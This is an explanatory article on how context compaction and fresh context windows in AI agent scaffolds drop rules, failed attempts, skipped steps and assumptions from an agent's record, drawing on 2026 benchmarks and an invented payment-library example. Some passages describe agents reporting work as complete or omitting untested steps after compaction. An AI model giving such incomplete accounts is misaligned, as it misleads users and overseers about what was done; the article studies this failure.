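# What context compaction and fresh context windows erase from an AI agent's record of its work

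## Why an agent's history gets shortened, and what a record of work contains

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages, often over hundreds of steps. The model only takes in and produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold (many authors say "harness"), does everything else, including supplying the tools, storing the history and deciding when to shorten it. When the model writes a request to run some tests, known as a tool call, the scaffold runs them and adds the output to the history. The model then reads the history again to produce the next step.

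A model can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). When the history of a task outgrows the window, the scaffold either replaces the older history with a summary, which is called compaction, or restarts the model from saved notes and files. When the agent finishes, it must use this shortened record to tell its user what it did, changed, skipped and assumed.

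### Why a million tokens is not enough

*Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Standing instructions, user messages, tool outputs, tool descriptions and, on recent models, the model's earlier reasoning all take up space in it. Anthropic's newer models have windows of a million tokens, and its other models have windows of 200,000. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and slightly over a million for GPT-5.4.

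Agents use up this space quickly. In *Context engineering*, a guide Anthropic published, He (2026) has an agent compare eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The documents alone total about 329,000 tokens. If the input exceeds the window, Anthropic's service rejects the request with an error.

Cost becomes a problem before the context window is full. The scaffold sends the whole history again at every step, so the total text the model processes grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. A hundred steps of 2,000 tokens leave a history of 200,000 tokens, but the model has read about 10 million in total. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem for one coding model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn,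 which suggests that the total counts the same history many times, though the excerpted average can't confirm it. Providers charge less for cached text, but Anthropic notes that it still occupies the window.

An agent's history is also shortened to preserve accuracy, because models use long inputs less well than short ones, a decline that researchers call context rot. *CORVUS* (2026) cites several earlier studies of this decline. Liu and colleagues showed that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, and Du and colleagues showed that performance can fall with length even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the drops reported in this literature at 14 to 85%.

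Agents can also do worse when their history is long. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites work on web agents whose success rate could fall from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window, but the agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), models searching for answers gave up, or gave wrong answers they were unsure of, long before they filled the context window. Hard questions also lead to long searches, which may explain part of this, but these outcomes were also common among failures on easy and moderately difficult questions.

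Length itself may not be what does the damage. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 126,473 retrieval trials on five models. When neutral filler surrounded the fact to be found, accuracy on four of the five models stayed between 0.97 and 1.00, up to 4,000 tokens on all four and up to 32,000 on one. Adding a single statement that gave the same item a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. How much attention the relevant fact kept explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, while length (on a log scale) explained only 2 to 8%. These inputs are short by an agent's standards, but an agent's history is full of competing values, such as a file before and after an edit, or an abandoned plan and its replacement. If competition is the cause, facts will be hard to retrieve reliably from such a history at almost any length.

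*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) weakens the usual argument that shortening an agent's history improves its accuracy. It compares agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps using their natural history, a compressed history or a history padded to be longer. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the natural history (a slope of −0.44 in log-odds) and by about half with the compressed one (−0.69). Padding made no statistically detectable difference to the slope. This suggests that the decline comes from carrying out many dependent steps, and that cutting the history makes it worse. The paper's warning is about naive truncation, and a careful summary may do better. Context limits and cost are therefore firmer reasons for shortening a history than accuracy, since any gain in accuracy depends on removing clutter while keeping the useful parts.

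### Three places where a record can live

The context window, the transcript and the workspace each hold a record of the work. The transcript is the full log of messages, tool calls and tool outputs, which the scaffold can store even when the model can no longer read it. The workspace consists of the files, code repository, databases and other outside state that the agent has been changing.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial system built on this separation. An append-only log records every event, a sandbox holds the files and runs the code, and the scaffold chooses what to pass from the log into the window. The workspace matters because it provides a check on the log and the window. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that claims at the end of its transcript to have booked the flight. Whether it succeeded depends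 on whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

Text removed from the window can remain in the other two places. UK AISI's *Compaction*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's agent-testing software, states that compaction there changes only the model's input and that the agent keeps the full message history. Such retention isn't automatic everywhere, and Anthropic cautions that the scaffold can recover compacted messages only if it stored them.

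Storing a record also does not return it to the model's context. The agent needs a way to look things up, which some scaffolds provide. Anthropic's system can fetch stretches of the event log, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives each agent a channel to its own earlier trace. But an agent has to know or suspect that something is missing before it looks, and a summary that leaves out a fact usually contains no sign that it did.

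The workspace preserves the effects of an agent's actions but very little of the thinking behind them. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that in coding tasks the repository keeps the concrete results, so the summary has to carry prior decisions, rejected alternatives and unresolved next steps. Salle and colleagues add the user's rules to that list. After a compaction, an agent can re-read its own files but not a rule that existed only in the conversation.

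### Compaction, fresh windows and the notation P + M + R

Compaction means replacing older history in the context window with something shorter, usually a written summary. The model that writes the summary, called the summariser, is often the same model that does the task. A lighter method clears old tool outputs but keeps the record that the agent made each call, on the assumption that the agent can fetch the output again. UK AISI offers another method that only removes older messages.

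A fresh context window starts with only instructions and saved records, without the earlier conversation. Anthropic's engineers made their scaffold reset to a fresh window because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and Anthropic says the resets had become "dead weight".

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, supply a convenient notation for compaction. **P** is the fixed prompt, meaning the standing instructions and the task, which the scaffold never compresses. **M** is the summary. **R** is the most recent interaction, which the scaffold keeps word for word. **H** is the stretch of history since the last compaction. At the *t*-th compaction the window changes as follows:

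> before: P + Mₜ₋₁ + Hₜ + Rₜ
>
> after: P + Mₜ + Rₜ

After compaction, the agent continues from its prompt, a summary of its earlier work and the most recent messages. It has no other access to its history, and the summariser will later write the next summary partly from the current one.

Scaffolds fill in these letters differently. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt, adds the summary as a new user message and retains one recent step, an action with its result. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the new window contains only the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue, so even the user's first message counts as history and R is empty. This difference matters because an instruction in H is lost unless the summariser writes it down, whereas P is always kept.

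Most scaffolds compact when the window is nearly full, usually at 90 to 95% according to Salle and colleagues; UK AISI sets its default at 90%. Others start much sooner. According to He, the default in Anthropic's own service is 150,000 tokens, which is 15% of a million-token window. In *Slipstream*, Chen and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads. So a bigger window does not necessarily mean fewer compactions. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* objects to waiting for the limit, because by then stale and mistaken material has been in the window for many steps. It also objects to compacting at regular intervals, which can interrupt the agent halfway through a subtask.

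Errors in the summary are hard to notice once it is in place. Chen and colleagues call the handoff irreversible in ordinary compaction, because every later step depends on the summary and will look consistent with it. People cannot always check the summary either. OpenAI describes the compacted item its service returns as encrypted, opaque and not intended for humans to interpret.

### An invented example: the payment library

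In an invented example, the owner of an online shop asks an agent to upgrade the shop's payment library to version 4. While the agent is working, the owner sends a second message telling it to leave the billing folder alone.

The agent installs version 4.2, finds that it breaks login, and falls back to 4.1. It edits six files to work with 4.1. It skips the integration tests, which run the shop's code against the payment provider's test server, because it has no credentials for that server. One of the six files converts payment timestamps. The agent assumes these are in UTC, the international reference time, but has found nothing that confirms it.

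The full transcript, if the scaffold stores it, contains all of this. The workspace and the summary contain less:

| Item | Content | What the workspace shows | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Goal | Upgrade the payment library to version 4 | Version 4.1 in place | Kept |
| (b) Rule | Leave the billing folder alone | An unchanged folder, with no reason given | Lost |
| (c) Finished work | Edits to six files | The edits | Kept |
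| (d) Failed attempt | Version 4.2 broke login | Version 4.1, with no reason given | Lost |
| (e) Skipped step | No integration tests, for lack of credentials | Nothing | Lost |
| (f) Assumption | Timestamps are in UTC | Code that treats them as UTC | Lost |

Suppose the history now reaches the threshold, and the summariser writes this:

> The user wants the payment library upgraded to version 4. Version 4.1 is installed and six files now use the new interface. The remaining steps are to look for leftover calls to the old interface and then report to the user.

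Nothing in it is false, and a busy colleague might leave the same note. But the leftover calls are in the billing folder. The owner's rule came in the second message, so it was in H, not P, and the agent that continues from P + M + R has every reason to finish the upgrade there. It may also notice that 4.2 is newer than 4.1 and reinstall 4.2.

Real agents make mistakes of this kind. Chen and colleagues show a trace in which the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent did so and broke the code. That summary misstated the task, but about 90% of the failures across their workloads came from omission, as in the payment example. The omission in that example also affects the final report. If the owner asks how the integration tests went, the window no longer contains the fact that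 the agent never ran them.

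## What summarisers are asked and trained to write down

Summarising, as in the payment example, is one way to shorten a history. Several other methods use no summariser and lose different things. What a summariser writes depends on its prompt and training, and neither does much to make it record a step that the agent skipped.

### What each method deletes

The simplest method drops the oldest messages. UK AISI calls this trimming in Inspect, its agent-testing software. By default, trimming keeps all system and input messages, plus the newest 80% of the conversation's messages. But a message's age is a poor guide to whether the agent still needs it. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) point out in *Beyond Compaction* that dropping the oldest messages can remove the tool call that defined a variable the agent is still using.

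Inspect also has an "edit" method, a version of the lighter method described earlier. It first clears reasoning blocks, where a model thinks before it acts, from all but the latest turn. It then removes the results of all but the three most recent tool uses, though by default it keeps the calls. An agent may therefore see that it ran some tests but not whether they passed. Clearing the reasoning is probably worse for a later report. The payment agent's assumption about UTC and its reason for skipping the integration tests produced no tool output, so they may appear only in the reasoning.

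Min and Chen test two more methods that write no new text. LLMLingua deletes individual tokens that a smaller language model rates as uninformative, and Fast-Jev uses a scoring model to choose which tool calls and results to keep.

For summary compaction in *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold appends a summarising instruction to the history, and the agent's own model answers it. Inspect does the same by default but lets the operator name a different model. The choice of model can affect the agent's success rate. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent, Li and colleagues measured a success rate on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, of 50.5% when the agent wrote its own summaries, 55.5% when Qwen3.5-27B wrote them and 49.0% when Qwen3-30B-A3B did. Inspect's recommended setting instead uses the model provider's own compaction where it can, which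 for OpenAI's models produces the encrypted item described earlier.

Semenov and Dorofeev propose a more structured method without a summariser, called Context Window Lifecycle (CWL). The agent marks the start and end of each episode of its work and labels the episode as exploration (such as searching and reading) or action (such as editing files). When it opens an action episode, it also names the exploratory episodes that the action relies on. If the history exceeds a token budget, a fixed procedure shortens it:

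1. The procedure picks the oldest finished action episode. If there is none, it picks the oldest exploratory episode whose dependent actions have all gone.
2. It strips that episode in stages: reasoning (for exploration only), then bulky search results, then file reads and commands with their outputs, and finally the whole episode.
3. It checks the length after each stage and stops as soon as the history fits.

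User messages always stay. An exploratory episode leaves behind a description that the agent wrote when closing it, but an action episode leaves nothing, because the marking tool rejects descriptions for actions. Semenov and Dorofeev justify this on the grounds that an action's effects persist in the workspace.

That is true of the six edited files in the payment example, but not of version 4.2, which the agent installed and then replaced. If the agent had labelled that attempt as an action, CWL would delete it early. CWL would keep the owner's rule about the billing folder word for word.

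In the main test of CWL, an agent using GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in one session with an 80,000-token budget. It solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. The tasks are independent, so the agent needed nothing from earlier ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether CWL keeps what a dependent task or a final report would need.

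Semenov and Dorofeev also ran a small case study with dependent tasks. On the Linux kernel, ordinary compaction lost details of the first task that the second one needed, and the agent had to look them up again. The CWL run kept those details, but later got stuck in a loop and needed manual help. CWL also depends on the agent's own labels, so if the agent fails to declare a dependency, the procedure may delete exploration that an action still relies on.

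### What the prompts request

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts on 8 October 2026 from the official repositories or documentation of agent systems. They marked which of four kinds of content each one requests, and found that 21 request decisions or next steps. Their marks add up as follows:

| Content | Requested | Requested in a weaker form | Not requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed state and results | 23 | 0 | 6 |
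| Decisions | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Next steps or pending work | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| The user's goals or constraints | 18 | 2 | 9 |

For decisions, a prompt in the weaker form asks what the agent decided but not why. Eighteen prompts ask for decisions, and only nine ask for the reasons. In the payment example, the decision is to stay on version 4.1, and the reason is the broken login.

The survey has no category for failed attempts, skipped steps, assumptions or what the agent verified, so it can't show how many of the 29 prompts call for them. It also puts goals and constraints in one column, so a prompt that calls for only the goal counts the same as one that calls for the user's rules.

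The summary prompts in Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source coding agent OpenCode cover all four kinds of content in full. The prompt in OpenAI's Codex CLI does too, except that it omits the reasons for decisions. Min and Chen excluded Anthropic's Claude Code because its prompt is unpublished, but they included one from Anthropic's software development kit that covers all four.

Four other prompts allow a closer comparison. Min and Chen print the one used by OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in its "safeguard" mode. Li and colleagues and *RECAP* print the prompts they used in training, and UK AISI describes Inspect's default. *RECAP*'s contains, word for word, the line that Min and Chen quote from Codex CLI, "What remains to be done (clear next steps)", so the Codex prompt may be similar. The table compares what the four prompts request with the items in the payment example:

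| Item | OpenClaw | Li and colleagues | *RECAP* | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Goal | Yes | Yes | No, but the scaffold keeps the task prompt | Yes |
| (b) Rule | Yes | Yes, as part of all user messages | Yes | Not by name |
| (c) Finished work | As current state | Yes | Yes | As current state |
| (d) Failed attempt | No | Yes, as errors and their handling | No | Not by name |
| (e) Skipped step | Only as an open task | Only as a pending task | Only as remaining work | Only as a next step |
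| (f) Assumption | No | No | No | Not by name |

None of the four explicitly calls for a record of what the agent verified or left unverified. A skipped step fits only under pending work, and fits badly. The payment agent can't run the integration tests without credentials, so it may not regard them as a next step. Even if the summariser lists them as pending, the entry may disappear once the agent considers the upgrade finished, which is when the owner needs to know that the tests weren't run.

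OpenClaw's prompt may make summaries more likely to omit failed attempts. From the second compaction onwards, it includes an instruction to prune "stale, duplicate, or superseded details". A summariser could easily treat an abandoned installation of version 4.2 as one of these details.

A summary may omit something the prompt asks for. OpenClaw's scaffold enforces part of its prompt by checking that the summary has the five required headings, preserves identifiers such as file paths and account numbers, and puts the user's task first among the pending requests. If a summary fails, the scaffold requests another, and if that fails too, it cancels the compaction. It has no similar check that the summary keeps rules or decisions.

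The summaries themselves show the same emphasis. Min and Chen examined 667 OpenClaw summaries from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Of the 26,881 entries in them, about 40 per summary, 54% were exact identifiers, 16% were decisions and 16% were constraints. The rest were open tasks and pending requests, many of which had no source in the history. Work with apps involves many identifiers, so the proportions may differ in coding.

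Scaffolds also differ in which user messages they keep verbatim. CWL keeps every one. Inspect keeps system messages and input messages when it summarises or trims. Min and Chen's version of OpenClaw keeps the first user message, and *RECAP* keeps the original task prompt. Li and colleagues' formula for the new context contains the system prompt, the summary and the last two steps, but not the user's original instruction. Their summariser receives the full instruction, but afterwards the agent depends on the summary for it. The payment owner gave the rule in a second message, so of these methods only CWL is certain to keep it verbatim.

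### How long the summaries are, and how much they vary

A prompt can list nine kinds of content, as Li and colleagues' does, and still get a short answer. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, measured how much four open models wrote when summarising histories of different lengths. The histories came from question answering over Wikipedia documents and from long dialogues, not from coding. These are the average lengths:

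| History (tokens) | Summary (tokens) | Summary as share of history |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 47.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,297 | 15.8% |
| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4.2% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3.1% |

The history grew 48-fold and the summary only about threefold. Cim and colleagues state in their introduction that compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, but on these figures that is true only of long histories, which are the kind agents usually compact. A summariser with room for 3,000 tokens has to leave out nearly everything in a long history, and it can easily omit the fact that a step was never done.

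Cim and colleagues conclude that models largely ignore instructions about length, but their results only partly support this. When asked to summarise a 4,000-token history in one sentence, the models wrote roughly 400 tokens. The wording of the prompt did matter for one model, gpt-oss-120B, when it summarised a 96,000-token history from the question-answering test. Its summaries were 0.8% of the input when the prompt asked for a concise summary and 4.2%, about five times as long, when it asked for a very detailed one, though even the longer summaries were small compared with the history.

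They also had each model summarise the same history ten times with the same prompt. At 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation of summary length was between 20% and 34% of the average, depending on the model. At 96,000 tokens, it was between 43% and 172%. The 172% figure implies that the longest of that model's ten summaries was more than three times the average length.

The summaries also varied in content. Cim and colleagues measured how similar the ten summaries were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.65 to 0.83 at 4,000 tokens and 0.47 to 0.62 at 96,000. Each setting had only ten runs, and the trend isn't smooth. One model's summary lengths varied about as little at 64,000 tokens as at 4,000.

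They did not track which facts appeared in some runs but not others. But with this much variation, it seems likely that summaries of the same history would sometimes mention a skipped step and sometimes omit it.

Their remedy is to split the history into blocks and summarise them in parallel. Each call receives the history up to the end of its own block but summarises only that block, and the scaffold joins the summaries in order. gpt-oss-120B's combined summary came to 12–34% of the history with 4,000-token blocks and 27–51% with 2,000-token blocks. Accuracy on later questions also rose as the blocks got smaller. The method is attractive for a record of work because early events get their own share of the summary instead of competing for space with later ones, but it does not specifically address events that never happened.

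### What training rewards

Developers can also train a model to write better summaries. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely. Li and colleagues use this to train summaries and actions together. Every part of a run receives the same reward, which depends only on whether the agent completed the task correctly. They chose not to reward summary quality separately, because a hand-designed measure might not reflect which details help the agent continue. Their method is already used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

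Such a reward is a weak guide to what any single summary should contain. A summary written early in a run affects the outcome only through all the steps that follow, any of which may also succeed or fail for other reasons. Li and colleagues reduce the credit for earlier parts of the run accordingly:

> credit = (γλ)ᴺ × A

Here *A* is the local estimate of how much better than expected a token turned out, *N* is the number of trained tokens in later parts of the run, and γλ is a factor slightly below 1. If γλ were 0.9999, a summary followed by 20,000 trained tokens would receive about 14% of the credit it would get at the end of the run.

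The training improved the summaries. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 SWE-bench Verified tasks on a scale from 0 to 5, and compared their model with one trained without compaction. The score for preserving requirements rose from 3.67 to 4.00 and the score for valid next steps from 3.14 to 3.43, but the score for preserving the history of failures rose only from 3.38 to 3.48. The ordering of these gains is tentative, since the overall gain of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.42. The grading had no separate score for skipped steps or assumptions. Li and colleagues found that some of the weaker summaries described the task as complete because the tests passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement.

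*RECAP* criticises training on task success alone, on the grounds that it obscures the effect of each compaction. It keeps the task reward and adds a second objective, which is that the agent should behave after compaction as it would have with the full history:

> total objective = task success − λ × behaviour distortion

Here λ is a weight, unrelated to the λ in Li and colleagues' formula. Behaviour distortion is the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the summary and with the full history. A summary gets more credit if this divergence is small, and training also pushes the agent's later actions towards what it would have done with the full history.

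Compared with training on task success alone, this raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 58.2% to 62.8% on a search benchmark and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. When *RECAP* tested the summary reward without the training of later actions, accuracy was 56.7% and 47.9%, so most of the gain did not come from that reward alone.

Neither paper tests whether training changes how often a summary records skipped steps, so this is an inference from the rewards. Suppose two summaries of the payment work are identical except for an extra line in one, noting that the agent did not run the integration tests because it had no credentials. If the agent writes the same code either way, the task reward is the same, and training on task success does not favour the summary with the extra line. It might even favour the summary without it, if the line leads the agent to waste steps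 looking for credentials. The model may still record skipped steps because of its earlier training or because it is prompted to, but this reward does not reinforce doing so.

*RECAP*'s added objective could help a little. The coding agent's prompt includes an instruction to summarise its verification briefly before finishing, and a model with the full history might mention that it had not run some tests. A summary that omitted this would cause some divergence and lose some credit. But the training code averages the divergence over every token the agent writes after the compaction, so the few tokens about testing would count for very little. The comparison also stops at the next compaction. If the agent compacts again before it finishes, the earlier summary loses no credit for the omission, and the "full history" used to judge the later summary already lacks any mention of the skipped tests.

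## What summaries keep well enough to finish the task

Training on task success rewards a summary if the agent goes on to finish the task. In several experiments from 2026, researchers apply the same test by cutting off the history, letting an agent continue from the summary and checking whether it succeeds. Measuring what a summary retains more directly can lead to a different judgment of it.

### Questions, checklists and continuations

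One direct way to test a summary is to give a model only the summary and ask it questions that the full history could answer. Cim and colleagues scored their block-by-block summaries this way. The result depends heavily on who writes the questions. Asking "Did the integration tests pass?" would immediately expose the gap in the payment summary, but only someone who already suspected the gap would ask, and the agent that continues from the summary isn't given a question that points to it.

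CompAct-Bench uses checklists to test summaries more systematically. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read 200 agent histories and list what an agent would need to continue, about 28 items per history. The same model then looked for each item in summaries written by twelve models. It marked 69.1% of the items as preserved, 25.3% as omitted and 5.6% as distorted. Chen and colleagues reviewed a subset of these judgements by hand but report no agreement rate. The lists cover only what the agent needs to continue, so they may leave out facts that matter only to the final report.

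Checklists can also miss differences in wording that change what the agent does next. In one search task, the agent had found an article that matched a rare clue but had eight authors where the question required seven. All twelve summaries recorded the mismatch, so a checklist that checked only for the mismatch would score them the same. Three summaries listed the article as ruled out and one only noted the mismatch, and the agent succeeded with all four. The other eight left it as a possible answer, and with five of those the agent used up its remaining actions without finding the right one.

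Letting an agent continue from its summary avoids these problems, because it tests whether the summary kept what the agent turns out to need. But it doesn't test whether the summary kept information the agent can find again or do without, such as the fact that the payment agent skipped the integration tests.

### A tenth of the history and no spare actions

CompAct-Bench tests continuation on 200 tasks. These are 79 questions that require many web searches, 96 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 25 workspace tasks from an internal suite. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding and GPT-5.5 Codex for the workspace tasks. Only the summariser changed. Chen and colleagues built each test from a run that had succeeded:

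1. The agent attempted a candidate task three times, and they kept the task only if it succeeded every time.
2. They took one of the successful runs and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. Each task has a single cut.
3. A summariser shortened the history before the cut to about 10% of its characters.
4. The agent continued from the original instructions, the summary and the files as they stood at the cut. It could take only as many actions as the original run had taken after that point.

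Models seldom hit a requested length, so Chen and colleagues sent each summary back to be trimmed or expanded until it was close to the target. This took 5 to 12 calls on average, depending on the model. The step stops a summariser from scoring higher by writing more, but ordinary scaffolds don't include it.

On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). It averaged 43% on search tasks, 74% on coding tasks and 32% on workspace tasks, though the last figure is based on only 25 tasks.

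Chen and colleagues also tested what the agent could do with neither the history nor a summary. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the rows with a summary are averages over the twelve summarisers:

| What the agent had besides its instructions | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: summary and the files from the cut | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Coding: the files from the cut only | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
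| Coding: the original, unedited files only | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Search: summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Search: nothing | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |

The coding rows show that much of an agent's progress is in its files. At the 75% cut, an agent that had lost its whole history still fixed 71.9% of the bugs if it had the edited files, but only 15.6% if it had to start from the original ones. Keeping the edits raised the fix rate by 56 points, and adding the summary raised it by another 14. At the 25% cut, the summary made no measurable difference, since the gap of 2.7 points is less than one of the 33 tasks in that group.

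Edits accumulate over a run, which probably explains why coding got easier at later cuts. At the 25% cut, 30% of the runs had edited a file, and at the 75% cut, 88% had. Across all cuts, the agent succeeded on 86.9% of the tasks with an earlier edit and 53.0% of those without one. Among tasks with an earlier edit, the success rate was about the same whether the agent had already run tests (86.5%) or not (87.2%). So these scores are probably weak evidence of whether a summary records what the agent verified.

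Even in coding, an agent can still lose progress that it has not yet written to a file. While working on a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent had found the helper function it needed but had not used it when its context was cut. It fixed the bug with four of the eight summaries that named the function and with none of the four that left it out. When the summary left the function out, the agent spent about half of its eight remaining actions finding it again.

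Web search leaves no files behind, so the summary has to record all the agent's progress. Having a summary raised success by 26 or 27 points at every cut. Success with a summary fell by 18 points between the earliest and latest cuts, but success without one fell by about the same amount, because the agent had to start again with fewer actions left. The falling scores alone therefore don't show that later summaries were less useful. Later summaries may well have preserved a smaller share of the progress, though, since a perfect summary would probably have added more points when there was more progress to hand over.

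The length of the history doesn't explain much either, since Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and success within each kind of task. In one search, the agent had made 145 rounds of searches before the cut and still had no candidate answer. Its history was about 700,000 characters long, but very little of it mattered, and the agent succeeded with eleven of the twelve summaries. It typically needed 14 more actions, where the original run had needed 49.

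### The control that CompAct-Bench lacks

CompAct-Bench has no control in which the agent continues from the same cut with its full history and the same limit on actions, so we can't be sure that compaction caused the whole drop from 100% to 56.7%. Chen and colleagues rely instead on three screening runs, in which the agent solved every one of these tasks each time. They argue that such an agent is unlikely to fail a task through ordinary variation.

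I don't think the screening runs can bear that weight, because the limit on actions comes from a single successful run.

 Suppose the agent repeated the last part of that run with its full history. The original and the repeat would be two draws from the same distribution, so neither is more likely to be the longer one:

> P(repeat takes longer) = (1 − P(both take the same number of actions)) / 2

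Even if a summary lost nothing, then, up to half of the repeats could exceed the action limit by chance. This matters because the agent ran out of actions in more than 91% of the failures in each kind of task. In one search task, the agent had only three actions left and failed with all twelve summaries. With two of them, it had just found the right magazine when it ran out.

Chance can't explain everything. In coding, the agent succeeded 86.1% of the time at the latest cut, so the limit can't have stopped half of those runs. Successful searches used a median of only 55% of the actions allowed. But the screening is weaker than it looks, since a task that the agent solves 80% of the time would pass it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

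The scores may also be noisier than expected from the design. Each is supposed to average three continuations per summary, but eleven of the twelve overall scores equal a whole number of the 200 tasks, and averaging three continuations would often leave a third or two-thirds of a task. Every condition had the same limit on actions, so comparisons within the benchmark, such as those in the table, are safer than the drop from 100%.

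*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compares compaction with full history on six benchmarks of long tasks. It tests compaction thresholds from 36,000 tokens down to 6,000, with 22 comparisons for each of two models. With compaction, scores changed by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model lost more than two points in at most five of its comparisons.

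These are the results on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, the source of CompAct-Bench's coding tasks:

| Compaction threshold (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5: solved (%) | Compactions per task | GPT-5.6 Sol: solved (%) | Compactions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full history) | 70.0 | 0 | 84.4 | 0 |
| 36,000 | 73.6 | 0.3 | 88.8 | 0.4 |
| 24,000 | 72.0 | 0.8 | 85.0 | 0.9 |
| 18,000 | 74.8 | 1.0 | 85.0 | 1.5 |
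| 12,000 | 68.8 | 2.1 | 84.6 | 3.0 |

At the 36,000-token threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.4 points higher than with its full history, even though at least half of the tasks finished without a single compaction. This isn't evidence that compaction improves performance, because some of the gain is probably chance. If it is, differences of a few points elsewhere in the table mean little.

In a more demanding test, the agent compacted after every action. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of the bugs this way, almost the same as with full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, a loss of two points. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 47.2% to 51.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 87.6% to 84.3%, a difference of three tasks.

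Search did slightly worse. On FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that an agent answers from Wikipedia articles, both models lost 1.3 to 3.7 points of accuracy at every threshold. This fits CompAct-Bench's finding that search depends more on the summary, though the losses here are far smaller.

### Ten-hour tasks with files on disk

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on much longer tasks. Their agents had up to ten hours to replicate a machine-learning paper (PaperBench), six hours to rebuild a command-line program from its compiled version (ProgramBench) or ten hours to train a small language model (PostTrainBench). They used the same scaffold, OpenCode, throughout and varied the threshold at which it compacted between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

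Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every threshold on PaperBench and ProgramBench, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 5 and 0.7. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion for any model.

GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens but matched the other models at 260,000 and above, scoring about 0.60. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat.

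Frequent compaction may have caused the drop on PaperBench, since GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. But in the runs with the most compactions, the model spent most of its time repeating the same tests and re-reading files. A run that is going badly lasts longer and compacts more often, so failure may have caused some of the compactions. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries or have had more training in continuing from them, but they can't tell which.

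They also compared ways of compacting, all at the 160,000-token threshold. On PaperBench, the results were as follows:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model writes the summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, writes it | No clear change | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| The scaffold first discards older reasoning | No clear change | 0.43 | No clear change |
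| The scaffold also clears old tool outputs | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| The scaffold also saves the full history to a file | No clear change | No clear change | About 0.24 |

No method clearly beat the default on any of the three benchmarks. A weaker summariser, Haiku, lowered the two OpenAI models' scores by 16 and 20 points but did not measurably lower Claude Opus 4.6's, perhaps because Haiku and Opus come from the same developer. Li and colleagues' results also varied with the summariser, and one outside model produced better results than the agent's own. A summariser apparently has to suit the agent that reads its summaries, and results with one pair of models may not carry over to another.

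Before each compaction, the method that discards reasoning removed the reasoning from all but the last ten turns, so the summariser had a record of what the agent did in earlier turns but not why. GPT-5.4 evidently needed some of that reasoning, while the other two models either didn't need it or could work it out again.

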